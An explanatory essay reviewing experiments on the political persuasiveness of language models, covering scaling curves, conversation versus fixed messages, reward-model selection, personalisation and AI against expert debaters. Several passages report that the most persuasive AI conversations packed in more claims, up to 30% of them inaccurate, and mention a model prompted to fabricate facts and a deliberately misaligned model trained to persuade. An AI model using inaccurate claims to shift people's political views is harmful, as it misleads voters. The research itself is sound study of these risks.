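E is the persuasive effect and N is the number of parameters. L is the upper limit of the effect, k is the model size at which the effect reaches half that limit, and b sets how steeply the effect rises. The invented saturating formula in the first section is an example with L = 10, k = 10 and b = ½.

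The researchers compared the curves using three measures, and lower is better on each. AIC and BIC fall as a curve fits the data more closely and rise with each adjustable number it needs, with BIC rising more. The third measure is the average error when a curve predicts the result for a model that the researchers left out of the fit.

| Curve | Levels off at a limit? | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Error for omitted models |
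|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 3 | 3 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | No | 9 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11 | 3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95 | 88 | 3.17 |

The predicted gains for larger models depend heavily on the choice of curve. The log-logistic curve predicts a gain of less than 1 pp from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, and only 1.25 pp by 30 trillion. With a power law, the gain could be as much as 5 pp. As Hackenburg and colleagues say, the difference between 1 and 5 points can decide an election.

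But the data barely distinguish these curves. Although the log-logistic curve is clearly better than the logarithmic line by AIC, the two are nearly equal by BIC, and their errors in predicting omitted models differ by only 0.07. AIC probably overstates the difference, because this analysis treated readers as independent even though many had read the same message.

An S-shaped curve can also fit better because it flattens among small models. Models that write incoherent messages persuade nobody, so the true curve is probably flat at the bottom, which a logarithmic line can't match. The S-shaped curve would therefore have an advantage there even if persuasion kept rising among the largest models. The comparison doesn't show how much of the better fit comes from the small models and how much from the large ones.

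The evidence that persuasiveness levels off among the largest models depends heavily on the two commercial models. When the researchers assumed that these had 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the advantage of the S-shaped curves grew, because the same persuasive effect now came from models nearly six times as large. Post-training may have made the commercial models less persuasive, which would flatten the curve for a reason unrelated to size. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this unlikely, since such training would probably also harm creative writing and argument, and neither model had refused to write a message. Their later conversation experiments make the possibility harder to dismiss, because different releases of GPT-4o with the same estimated scale differed considerably in persuasiveness.

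The S-shaped curve and the task completion account support each other. If increasing a model's size mainly turns failed messages into competent ones, persuasion should be flat among models that nearly always fail, rise among those that sometimes succeed, and flatten again among those that nearly always succeed. This is a plausible account of the 2024 results. If it is right, the logarithmic line is a fair summary of the model sizes tested but a poor basis for predictions about larger models.

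### The 12-point ceiling

Both versions of the paper mention an estimated ceiling of about 12 percentage points, averaged across issues, but neither derives it in the main text. The estimate was already in the preprint, so it can't have come from the published paper's comparison of curves. The preprint reports a logarithmic fit and notes that adding quadratic and cubic terms did not improve the prediction. None of these curves approaches an upper limit.

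The logarithmic line passes straight through 12 pp. Starting from the average effect of 5.77 pp, it needs to rise by another 6.23 pp:

6.23 / 2.90 ≈ 2.15 tenfold increases, or about 140 times the parameters

A model 140 times as large as the average one would reach 12 pp, and an even larger model would exceed it. So the 12 pp figure needs a further assumption about where the gains stop. Without one, it is best treated as a rough guess.

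Hackenburg and colleagues write that the ceiling they report could be higher for models trained to persuade, and that their results may be a lower bound on what single messages can achieve. Their claim is about making general-purpose models larger. If better training could raise the ceiling, it isn't a limit on how far readers can be persuaded.

### What the plateau says about readers

Even if task completion fully explained the plateau, that would not be evidence of an audience limit. The experiment used only one format and didn't involve training a model to be more persuasive, so it can't show whether better 200-word arguments exist, whether the format leaves no room for them, or whether readers were already as persuaded as any argument could make them.

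The human messages provide some evidence for a limit that isn't specific to language models. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. If two very different kinds of writer are about equally persuasive, something they share may be limiting both, such as the length of the message or the resistance of the audience. But the human benchmark was only ten messages, with about 1,300 readers in total. The models had also learned to write from human text, so they may have produced much the same arguments as the human writers. In that case, the similar results would reflect shared habits more than a shared limit.

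The 2024 experiment is weaker evidence about the limits of skilled persuasion, and so for an audience limit, than political scientists' studies of campaign adverts. In both, changing the persuader appears to make little difference. But the adverts came from professionals who were trying to be as persuasive as possible, while much of the variation among the 24 models was in whether they could complete a simple writing task.

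### Whether better short messages are possible

The variation between individual messages suggests that 200 words do leave room for improvement, because otherwise competent messages on the same issue should all have about the same effect. After accounting for model size, other differences between models, and the issue, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp (2.86 to 3.98), compared with 0.98 pp for differences between models of the same size.

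If the effects follow a bell curve, a message one standard deviation above average would move readers by 9.2 pp, and a message two standard deviations above average would move them by 12.6 pp. So even a model of average size would write some messages whose effects exceed the supposed ceiling.

Each model wrote three messages per issue, and reliably picking the best of the three could then increase persuasion as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. The best of three random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 2.9 percentage points.

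Failed messages may account for much of this spread, though. More than half of the 720 messages came from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and some of those models produced both good arguments and nonsense. Suppose one message in five failed and moved nobody, while each of the rest moved readers by 7 pp. The average effect would be 5.6 pp and the standard deviation 2.8 pp, close to the real figures, even though all the competent messages were equally persuasive. In that case, picking the best of three would help only by avoiding failures, which the largest models already avoid.

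Knowing how much persuasive effects vary among messages with full marks would help to settle this. Anyone could estimate that variation, because the researchers have published the messages and the survey data. Identifying the best individual messages would be much harder. A typical message by a commercial model had about 80 readers, so the margin of error on its effect is more than 6 percentage points. A message that appeared to move people by 12 percentage points might owe that result to chance.

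Data on campaign adverts suggest that real differences in persuasiveness would remain among competent messages. Nearly all adverts are competent by the standards of the task completion score, yet the standard deviation of their effects in Hewitt and colleagues' data was between about 40% and 63% of the average. For an average of 5.77 pp, that would be a standard deviation of 2.3 to 3.6 pp. Written arguments may not vary as adverts do, but it would be surprising if all competent arguments on an issue were equally persuasive.

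Training a model to persuade might also produce better short messages. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), researchers took a model they had made misaligned, meaning that it departed from the behaviour its developers intended, and trained it on examples of persuasive text. After that training, its own texts changed attitudes 73% more than before. The gain depended on readers' starting opinions, and a large percentage increase can begin from a small effect. In the same experiment, texts by GPT-4 moved people no more than a neutral text did, even with a persuasive prompt and personalisation.

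That result is still evidence that short texts can be improved, because the improvement came from training, with no change in format. It is consistent with the 2024 experiment if general-purpose models write competent arguments but haven't learned which arguments work best. Making such a model larger would mostly make it more reliable at a task it can already do, while training it on what has persuaded people could teach it to choose better arguments.

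## The case that conversation and training bring further gains

The results for short messages don't show how much the same readers would change their views if the model could reply to them or had been trained to persuade. The largest test of both is the *Levers* study, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults.

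People rated their agreement with three statements about an issue and explained their view in writing. Most then had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and everyone rated the statements again at the end. Participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

The experiments randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, what post-training it had, which rhetorical strategy it was prompted to use, and whether it had information about the participant. This keeps the audience the same while the persuader changes, which is necessary to test whether the audience limits persuasion. Participants came from the survey platform Prolific and were not a representative sample, but the main results hardly changed when weighted to match the UK population by age, sex and education.

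### A conversation against a fixed message

GPT-4o's 200-word messages had an effect of 6.1 pp, and conversation with the same model added another 2.94 pp. For GPT-4.5, the messages had an effect of 6.9 pp and conversation added 3.60 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these gains as 41% and 52%. The second percentage matches the printed effects, but the first should be 48% if 2.94 and 6.1 are both right. On either figure, each model persuaded similar people considerably more through conversation than through a message. Part of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later.

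This audience's views could therefore shift by more than 6 or 7 percentage points. The short message limited these models' persuasive effect, as the narrower position in this debate predicts.

It's less clear why the conversation was more persuasive. The reader could raise objections and get answers, but a seven-turn conversation also contains far more argument than a 200-word text. Comparing the conversation with a fixed text of the same length would separate these two explanations.

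An earlier pair of experiments suggests that interaction alone may add little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 Americans) and on the place of teachers' own political opinions in the classroom (1,819). They randomly assigned people to one of four approaches or to a control group:

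- a single generic message
- a single message written for that person, using their traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the person's own reasons to change and offered no arguments itself

The effects did not increase in that order. Argyle and colleagues had expected them to, because theories of persuasion predict more change when a message fits the listener and when the listener thinks harder about it. The approaches that worked moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the conversation with arguments did about as well as the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

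This is the best evidence against a large benefit from conversation, but it conflicts with the *Levers* results less than it seems to. By their own estimate, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 pp. If conversation increases a message's effect by half, as it did in the *Levers* study, a 3 pp effect would rise to 4.5 pp. That 1.5 pp difference is about the smallest they could reliably detect. Their results do count against the idea that conversation adds a fixed 3 pp or more on every issue.

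The content of the conversations may also matter. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they aimed to use the same arguments in the single messages and the conversations. When another model summarised the core argument each person received, the arguments were much the same in both. Their sessions lasted from seconds to a few minutes, compared with nine minutes on average in the *Levers* study. If conversation persuades mainly by giving people more information, a long exchange full of new facts should persuade more than a single message, but a short exchange that repeats the message's argument should not. That would fit both sets of results, but neither team varied length and interaction separately.

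In the Argyle experiments, all participants initially disagreed with the position being argued, and they moved by 4 pp at most. In the British *Levers* study, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 pp on average. Argyle and colleagues used an older model and chose two divisive and prominent American issues, so the topic, the country or the model could explain the gap. The gap is a good reason not to treat the British figures as typical of all political persuasion.

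### Model scale in conversation

To measure returns to scale, Hackenburg and colleagues used 17 models without special training in persuasion. Training the largest took an estimated 64,000 times or so as much computation as training the smallest. They plotted each model's persuasive effect against the logarithm of its training computation and fitted a straight line.

| Models | Gain per tenfold computation | 95% interval |
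|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with the same post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The researchers also fitted a flexible curve that could bend wherever the data suggested. It did not predict results left out of the fitting significantly better than the straight line did, so the conversation data show no clear sign of the levelling off found with the S-shaped curve for short messages. With so few models, though, the test could easily miss a gentle bend.

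The low figure for developers' own models doesn't establish a plateau among the best systems, because these models differ in post-training as well as in scale. There are only seven of them, from three developers, so one unusual training method can substantially change the slope of the line.

xAI's Grok-3 was trained with an estimated 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, so at 1.83 percentage points (pp) per tenfold increase, it should be about 2 pp more persuasive. Its effect was 9.05 pp, which is 0.4 pp above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 2.7 pp below the March 2025 version. Scale therefore appears to help slightly or to do harm, depending on which version is used for the comparison. The computation figures are also outsiders' estimates, since the companies keep the real ones secret.

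The interval from −1.18 to 1.85 includes a loss of persuasiveness with scale, no change, and a gain as large as the one among the open models. A direct comparison suggests that the line for developers' models is flatter, by 1.39 pp per tenfold increase (0.11 to 2.72). This could be because scale stopped helping at the top or because the largest models had post-training that suits persuasion less well, but the comparison doesn't show which.

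### Whether conversation steepens the returns to scale

Hackenburg and colleagues write that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". If so, the flat results for short messages would have hidden a real advantage of larger models. The slopes of the two studies seem to point the other way, with 2.9 pp for static messages and 1.59 pp for conversation. But the first is the gain for ten times the parameters, while the second is for ten times the computation. For the open models, the researchers' figures for computation follow a standard approximation:

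Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

If a developer makes a model ten times larger but trains it on the same amount of text, computation rises tenfold and the predicted gain in conversation is 1.59 percentage points. If the amount of text also grows tenfold, computation rises a hundredfold and the predicted gain doubles to about 3.2 points.

The open models with the same post-training fall between these cases. From the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, to the largest, with 405 billion, parameters increase 810-fold and computation about 5,000-fold. On average, each tenfold increase in parameters came with about a 19-fold increase in computation.

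| Training text as the model grows tenfold | Computation | Gain, using the slope for all models | Gain, using the slope for uniform post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 times | 1.6 pp | 1.8 pp |
| Grows as it did among these open models | 19 times | 2.0 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Grows tenfold | 100 times | 3.2 pp | 3.7 pp |

The gain for static messages was 2.9 pp, with an interval from about 1.5 to 4.3 pp, and every value in the table lies within that interval. The two studies therefore don't show whether conversation steepens or flattens the returns to scale.

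Even if the units matched, other differences would make the comparison uncertain. The static experiment used American participants and issues, and it included models as small as 70 million parameters, while the conversation experiments started at 500 million. Models with only 70 million parameters often failed to write a coherent message, which makes the static experiment's line steeper for a reason that has little to do with skill in argument.

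In the *Levers* study, the advantage of conversation over a message was slightly larger for GPT-4.5 (3.60 pp) than for GPT-4o (2.94 pp), as one would expect if larger models gained more from conversation. But these figures come from separate experiments, and the two models differ in post-training. A proper test would give several open models of different sizes identical post-training, then randomly assign people to a message from or a conversation with one of them. For now, the evidence supports the simpler claim that conversation makes a given model more persuasive.

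### Training a model to persuade

In one case, post-training changed persuasion more than a tenfold increase in scale would. Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment tested two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers treat the two as equal in scale, but the later version was 3.50 pp more persuasive. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from scale.

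This is a single pair of models, which Hackenburg and colleagues picked out because its gap was the largest. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company changed, or whether persuasion was among its aims. The gap shows that post-training can greatly affect persuasiveness, but not how often it does or how to produce the effect.

The researchers therefore also trained models for persuasion, using two methods. In one, they trained open models to imitate the replies in 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that a conversation can change someone's opinion a lot because that person was easy to persuade, in which case imitating the model's replies would teach the new model little.

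The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how much the person's view would change. This method did not change the persuading model. At each turn, that model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

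The reward model added 2.32 pp to the open models' average effect, which was 7.3 pp without it. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the small Llama-3.1-8B's effect rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with an estimated 50 times as much computation. The comparison partly favors the small model because a version of GPT-4o chose its replies, but the small model, which can run on a laptop, wrote them.

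Among commercial models, the same method added much less. The average gain was 0.63 pp on top of an effect of 9.8 pp. Someone who believes in an audience limit could read this as the approach of a ceiling, since the gain shrank as the starting effect rose. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another reason, that commercial models write more consistent replies and so leave the judge less to choose from. Some simple mathematics shows why that would matter. If the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from picking the best-scored of twelve is:

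Gain ≈ 1.63 × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and those effects. If all twelve replies are equally good, s is zero and the judge can't help, even if the reader could be persuaded further. Halving s halves the gain. More candidates would make little difference, because going from 12 to 20 only raises the factor of 1.63 to 1.87.

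The results of the third experiment also fit poorly with a ceiling just above 9.8 pp, because the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 pp without any reward model. More persuasion was possible, but choosing among similar replies was probably a weak way to achieve it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their judge only compared replies written under the same rhetorical strategy. A judge that could also choose between strategies would have had more varied replies to compare.

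*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, an October 2026 study, found a 73% gain from training a model to imitate persuasive text, but almost no further gain from a later stage called preference optimisation. In that stage, the researchers gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had moved people more. The study used fixed texts written by an 8-billion-parameter model, with 835 American readers in five groups. The average change in agreement was 0.178 points on the study's scale before preference optimisation and 0.185 after it, compared with 0.056 for readers of a neutral text.

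Imitation helped in the 2026 study but had no measurable effect in the *Levers* study, where a judge trained on people's reactions helped instead. The different starting points may explain part of this. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold a competent conversation. The 2026 study began with a deliberately misaligned model and had no comparison group that used the ordinary version, so the training may partly have restored abilities the model had lost. Its preference stage also reused the data from the stage before, which left the model little new to learn.

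The 2026 study deserves less weight because the researchers did not register their plan in advance and because GPT-4's texts had no measurable effect. That result is odd, since many other experiments have found an effect for messages by similar models. The study adds some support for the view that training can make a small model more persuasive, but it doesn't establish which kind of training works.

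### What the better persuaders did differently

The *Levers* study also varied the prompt, giving each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use strategies from the research literature, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first listens at length to the other person's views. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

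The instruction to use facts worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 percentage points (pp), 27% more than the plain request's 8.34 pp. The next-best strategy gained 1.37 pp. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain request.

This result bears on the audience limit because theories of motivated reasoning predict roughly the opposite. If people mainly protect their political views, facts should do little to change their minds, and a persuader should do better by listening or appealing to values. But those approaches may have failed more because the persuader was a machine than because the strategies are weak. People may value being listened to by a human canvasser and care less about it when they know the listener is a machine.

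Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' counts on a sample of messages. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with an increase of about 0.30 pp (0.23 to 0.38) per additional claim. Across all conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect, and for 75% among developers' own models.

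It is less certain that the claims themselves cause the persuasion. The experiment randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change how confident or organised the model sounds. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

The reward model increased the number of claims in the open models' conversations by 1.15. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for 0.35 pp of persuasion, about a seventh of the 2.32 pp that the reward model added. Most of its benefit must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing more relevant claims or wording them better. The quality of what a model says, which a count of claims can't measure, seems to matter as well as the quantity.

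The extra claims were also less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that the fact-checking model rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that led the work, suggests one possible explanation, which is that a model runs out of solid facts and starts to use weaker ones.

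When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when told to use real facts, so the false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. Still, people can check very little during a nine-minute chat. Some of the extra persuasion may have come from evidence they would have rejected if they had checked it, so a persuader limited to true claims might have achieved less.

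### The small gain from personalisation

A model could also persuade better by tailoring its arguments to the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways. They put the person's starting opinion and written explanation into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and added those details to the input of the reward model used to select replies. The details included age, gender, education, party, ideology and trust in AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp.

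Smaller experiments had found no clear gain from tailoring. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the tailored message did about as well as the generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found that the targeted messages had no statistically significant advantage over untargeted ones. An average advantage of half a point would be far too small for most experiments to detect, so these results are compatible with that of the *Levers* study.

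The best-known evidence for a large benefit is Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a debate experiment with 900 participants. According to the summary in *Successive Training Stages*, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who had no such information. Because that comparison changes both the persuader and the personalisation, it can't isolate the effect of the personal data.

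Tailoring helps much only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect they found as support for theories in which people respond in much the same way. The effect could also be small because current models are poor at working out which argument suits whom, or because the experiments used the wrong personal details. In their reply to critics, Hackenburg and Margetts similarly called their own null result a possible lower bound on what models can achieve.

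Even without a profile, a model can learn about a person as they talk. Someone who says that a policy would cost too much, for example, has revealed which objection to answer. The 0.43 pp is therefore the value of having personal information in advance, on top of whatever the model learns from the conversation. Adapting to a person during the conversation could have a much larger effect, but these experiments didn't measure it separately.

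### What further movement says about an audience limit

The two versions of GPT-4o provide a direct test of whether persuasion had reached a human limit. The August 2024 version had an effect of 8.62 pp, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76 pp on a randomly assigned group from the same pool of people, on the same set of issues and in the same format. People like these participants could therefore move by more than 8.6 pp on these issues in a text conversation.

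This inference doesn't depend on what OpenAI changed. If the company secretly gave the later version more computation, the gap would be weaker evidence for the power of post-training, but that version would still have persuaded people more. Chatting alone can't explain the gap, since both groups chatted with an AI. To please the researchers, participants may have overstated how much they changed their minds, but that would explain the gap only if one version of GPT-4o encouraged overstatement much more than the other.

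Results from the reward model support the same conclusion for less persuasive models. It raised the average effect among the open models from 7.3 to about 9.6 percentage points, with the same scale, audience and format. In both cases, a small gain from making a model larger would have been a poor predictor of how much further people's views could shift.

To estimate what the best combination could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each mix of language model, post-training, instructions and personalisation. They used it to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured how much those participants' views had changed. Each prediction came from a version of the statistical model trained without that conversation's result, so a conversation could not be picked because its own result was high by chance.

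The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for all the conversations in the analysis. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 pp. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims overall. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 pp of the 6.5 pp difference in average effect.

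The 15.9 pp figure is an average over a selected set of conversations, not the result of a trial in which one system persuaded a new group of people. With 500 people and a standard deviation of 28 points, the margin of error would be about ±2.5 pp, though adjusting for starting opinions should reduce it. Even the bottom of that range is well above the average effect of any of the base models.

Any audience limit must therefore be higher than the effects of ordinary models in this format. It could be at 17 pp or 40 pp, or the only limit might be the end of the response scale. The experiments also cover only paid participants who had agreed to read and respond. That is the right group for explaining why larger models gained so little in similar experiments, but people elsewhere may give a persuader much less attention.

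Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that psychological limits on persuadability could restrict further gains. They cite two articles, "Epistemic Vigilance" by Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) and Hugo Mercier's "How Gullible are We?" (2017), and two books, Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* and Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason*. All four belong to the same line of thought on vigilance, and none contains a number that could be compared with 15.9 pp.

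The *Science* paper also cites the same two books, among other sources, for the very different claim that conversation is "a uniquely persuasive format". The two uses are compatible. In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves and convince others, and judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. A conversation lets the persuader keep offering reasons until one meets that stricter standard. Like Mercier's account of vigilance, the theory therefore gives little basis for expecting a ceiling on how persuasive someone with better reasons can be.

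Vigilance can reduce a model's persuasive effect without eliminating it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a message saying that the model was biased against their party. This warning reduced the correction of their misconceptions by 28% and lowered their trust in AI. Correcting a factual mistake may be easier than changing a political attitude, so the percentage may differ for attitudes. The result also leaves open whether vigilance reduces every persuader's effect by a similar proportion or holds all persuaders below a fixed level. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger persuaders would help to decide, because the stronger ones would keep most of their advantage under a proportional loss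 but lose it under a fixed level.

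## Whether better persuaders can still move the same audience

If people will move only so far on an issue, all sufficiently good persuaders should have about the same effect, and even better ones should add nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct test of this prediction in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their own question was whether AI could persuade better than expert humans, so they changed only the persuader and kept the participant pool, the issues and the text chat the same.

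### Five kinds of human persuader

Three of their four experiments measured attitudes, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people recruited through Prolific. Each person rated one of ten British policy stances on three scales from 0 to 100. The wording of each stance included its drawbacks, such as the expense to taxpayers and the lack of an elected head of state for the stance in favour of the monarchy. A web application then paired the person at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that talked about something neutral. The human persuaders were online at the same time as the AI, so chance alone decided who talked to whom. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted six turns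 and 14 minutes.

The least skilled persuaders were 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find more talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations and the most persuasive advanced after each round. The researchers invited about the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

The next group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which stances they expected to argue best, and the other human persuaders had to argue the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. A later experiment recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

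Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their persuasive effect as a fraction of the AI's, so a debater half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50. With that much money at stake, lack of effort is unlikely to explain a poor human result.

Finally, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, marked with how far each listener's opinion had shifted, and see what the AI would have written at any point in them.

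| Persuader | Number of people | Effect against control | 95% interval | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 3.3 to 6.1 | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.4 to 8.5 | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.8 to 8.7 | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 6.8 to 9.7 | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 pp | 7.7 to 11.8 | 4.1 pp |

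Estimates of the AI's own effect vary slightly with the analysis. Adding the two effect columns gives about 12.9 pp in the first experiment, 13.8 pp in the second and 12.8 pp in the one with canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the first two experiments together and found an effect of about 13.9 pp. The AI led on all ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the stance or knew less about the issue.

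In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers checked this with Lee bounds, a method that assumes the worst about who is missing. It removes the most favourable results from the group with fewer dropouts until the same share of each group remains. The AI was still more persuasive after this adjustment.

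### A plateau that belonged to the persuaders

If Hackenburg and colleagues had tested only humans, a reader could reasonably have concluded that British adults will move by about 10 points on these issues and no further. Debaters with years of competition experience were only about 1 pp more persuasive than talented amateurs, a difference well within the margin of error. Coaching added another 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), which was not statistically significant, although the coached debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 pp.

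The AI moved similar people about 4 percentage points more than the best humans did. Any ceiling on persuasion for this audience, on these issues and in this kind of chat, must therefore be higher than the most that human skill seemed able to achieve.

An average can obscure a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 humans in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, because the 43 returning debaters were counted both before and after coaching. None exceeded the AI's average. However, debaters in the first experiment had only about 18 conversations each, and the statistical method pulls such noisy estimates towards the group average, which would make an outstanding persuader look more ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were nominally better than the AI at the usual 5% threshold. About 16 would have passed that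 threshold by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

This is strong evidence against the third step in the case for an audience limit, that the quality of a message has little influence on how far people move. The effects of campaign adverts differ by a point or two, whereas the persuaders' effects here ranged from 4.7 to almost 14 percentage points with the same issues and audience. Much of the similarity in the adverts' effects is probably due to the adverts being alike.

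The gain from coaching is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. The 6.0 comes from the joint analysis. In the first experiment alone, the lead over the same group was 4.6 pp, and by that figure coaching narrowed it by only 0.5 pp. In either case, eight hours with the AI made the debaters little more persuasive, which suggests that they lacked something other than knowledge of its methods.

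### The same AI at human length and speed

A debater in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At the debaters' pace, one reply of that length would take more than eight and a half minutes, and six would take more than 50 minutes.

To find out how much this difference mattered, the second experiment included a constrained version of the AI. The researchers delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds and held them to an average of 51 words, close to what the debaters had managed before coaching. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore corrected each model's target every day:

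Next target = (51 − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations already complete. If a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its next target is (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. Individual replies could still be too long or too short, but the average over the whole experiment was about right.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5) less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. Shorter conversations can't explain this drop, because conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the constrained AI and 6.5 with the unconstrained AI.

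The *Levers* study left open whether a conversation persuades more than a fixed message because the model can respond or because it says more. The comparison also offers some evidence on this question. The constrained AI wrote only about 330 words in total, not vastly more than a 200-word message. Its effect was about 9.7 pp, while the fixed messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 pp. The gap hints at a benefit from responding to the person, but only weakly, because the models, issues and control groups all differed.

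### Whether this is a format limit

In one sense the result is clear evidence that the chat format limits persuasion. The same models, talking to similar people about the same issues, persuaded considerably less when their replies were limited to 50 words and spaced a minute and a half apart.

It is unclear whether 9.7 pp is the largest effect that such a narrow chat can produce. The AI and the coached debaters were very different persuaders but had the same effect, as one would expect if the format limited both. However, skill still made a large difference among the human persuaders. Ordinary workers had half the effect of coached debaters, so the format did not hold everyone to the same effect. The tie between the AI and the debaters could also be a coincidence, since they had different strengths. Nor had anyone trained the AI to be persuasive in 50 words. It was a model that usually gave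 long answers and had been instructed to keep them short.

The restriction also changed several things at once. Participants waited nearly ten minutes in total during a typical constrained conversation and rated it 6.4 points lower for enjoyment on a 100-point scale, so boredom may explain some of the lost persuasion. They also rated the constrained AI as more human, by 7.5 points, and people may judge arguments differently when they think a person is making them. Separate tests of short replies without a delay and long replies with a delay would show which restriction reduced persuasion.

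Human debaters were free to send 294 words in the chat, but in practice their own typing and thinking limited them. An organisation could partly overcome this limit by giving canvassers prepared paragraphs to paste in, or by having several people answer one voter. Humans may therefore be as good as AI at choosing what to say in a short reply, even though AI beats the best of them in live text.

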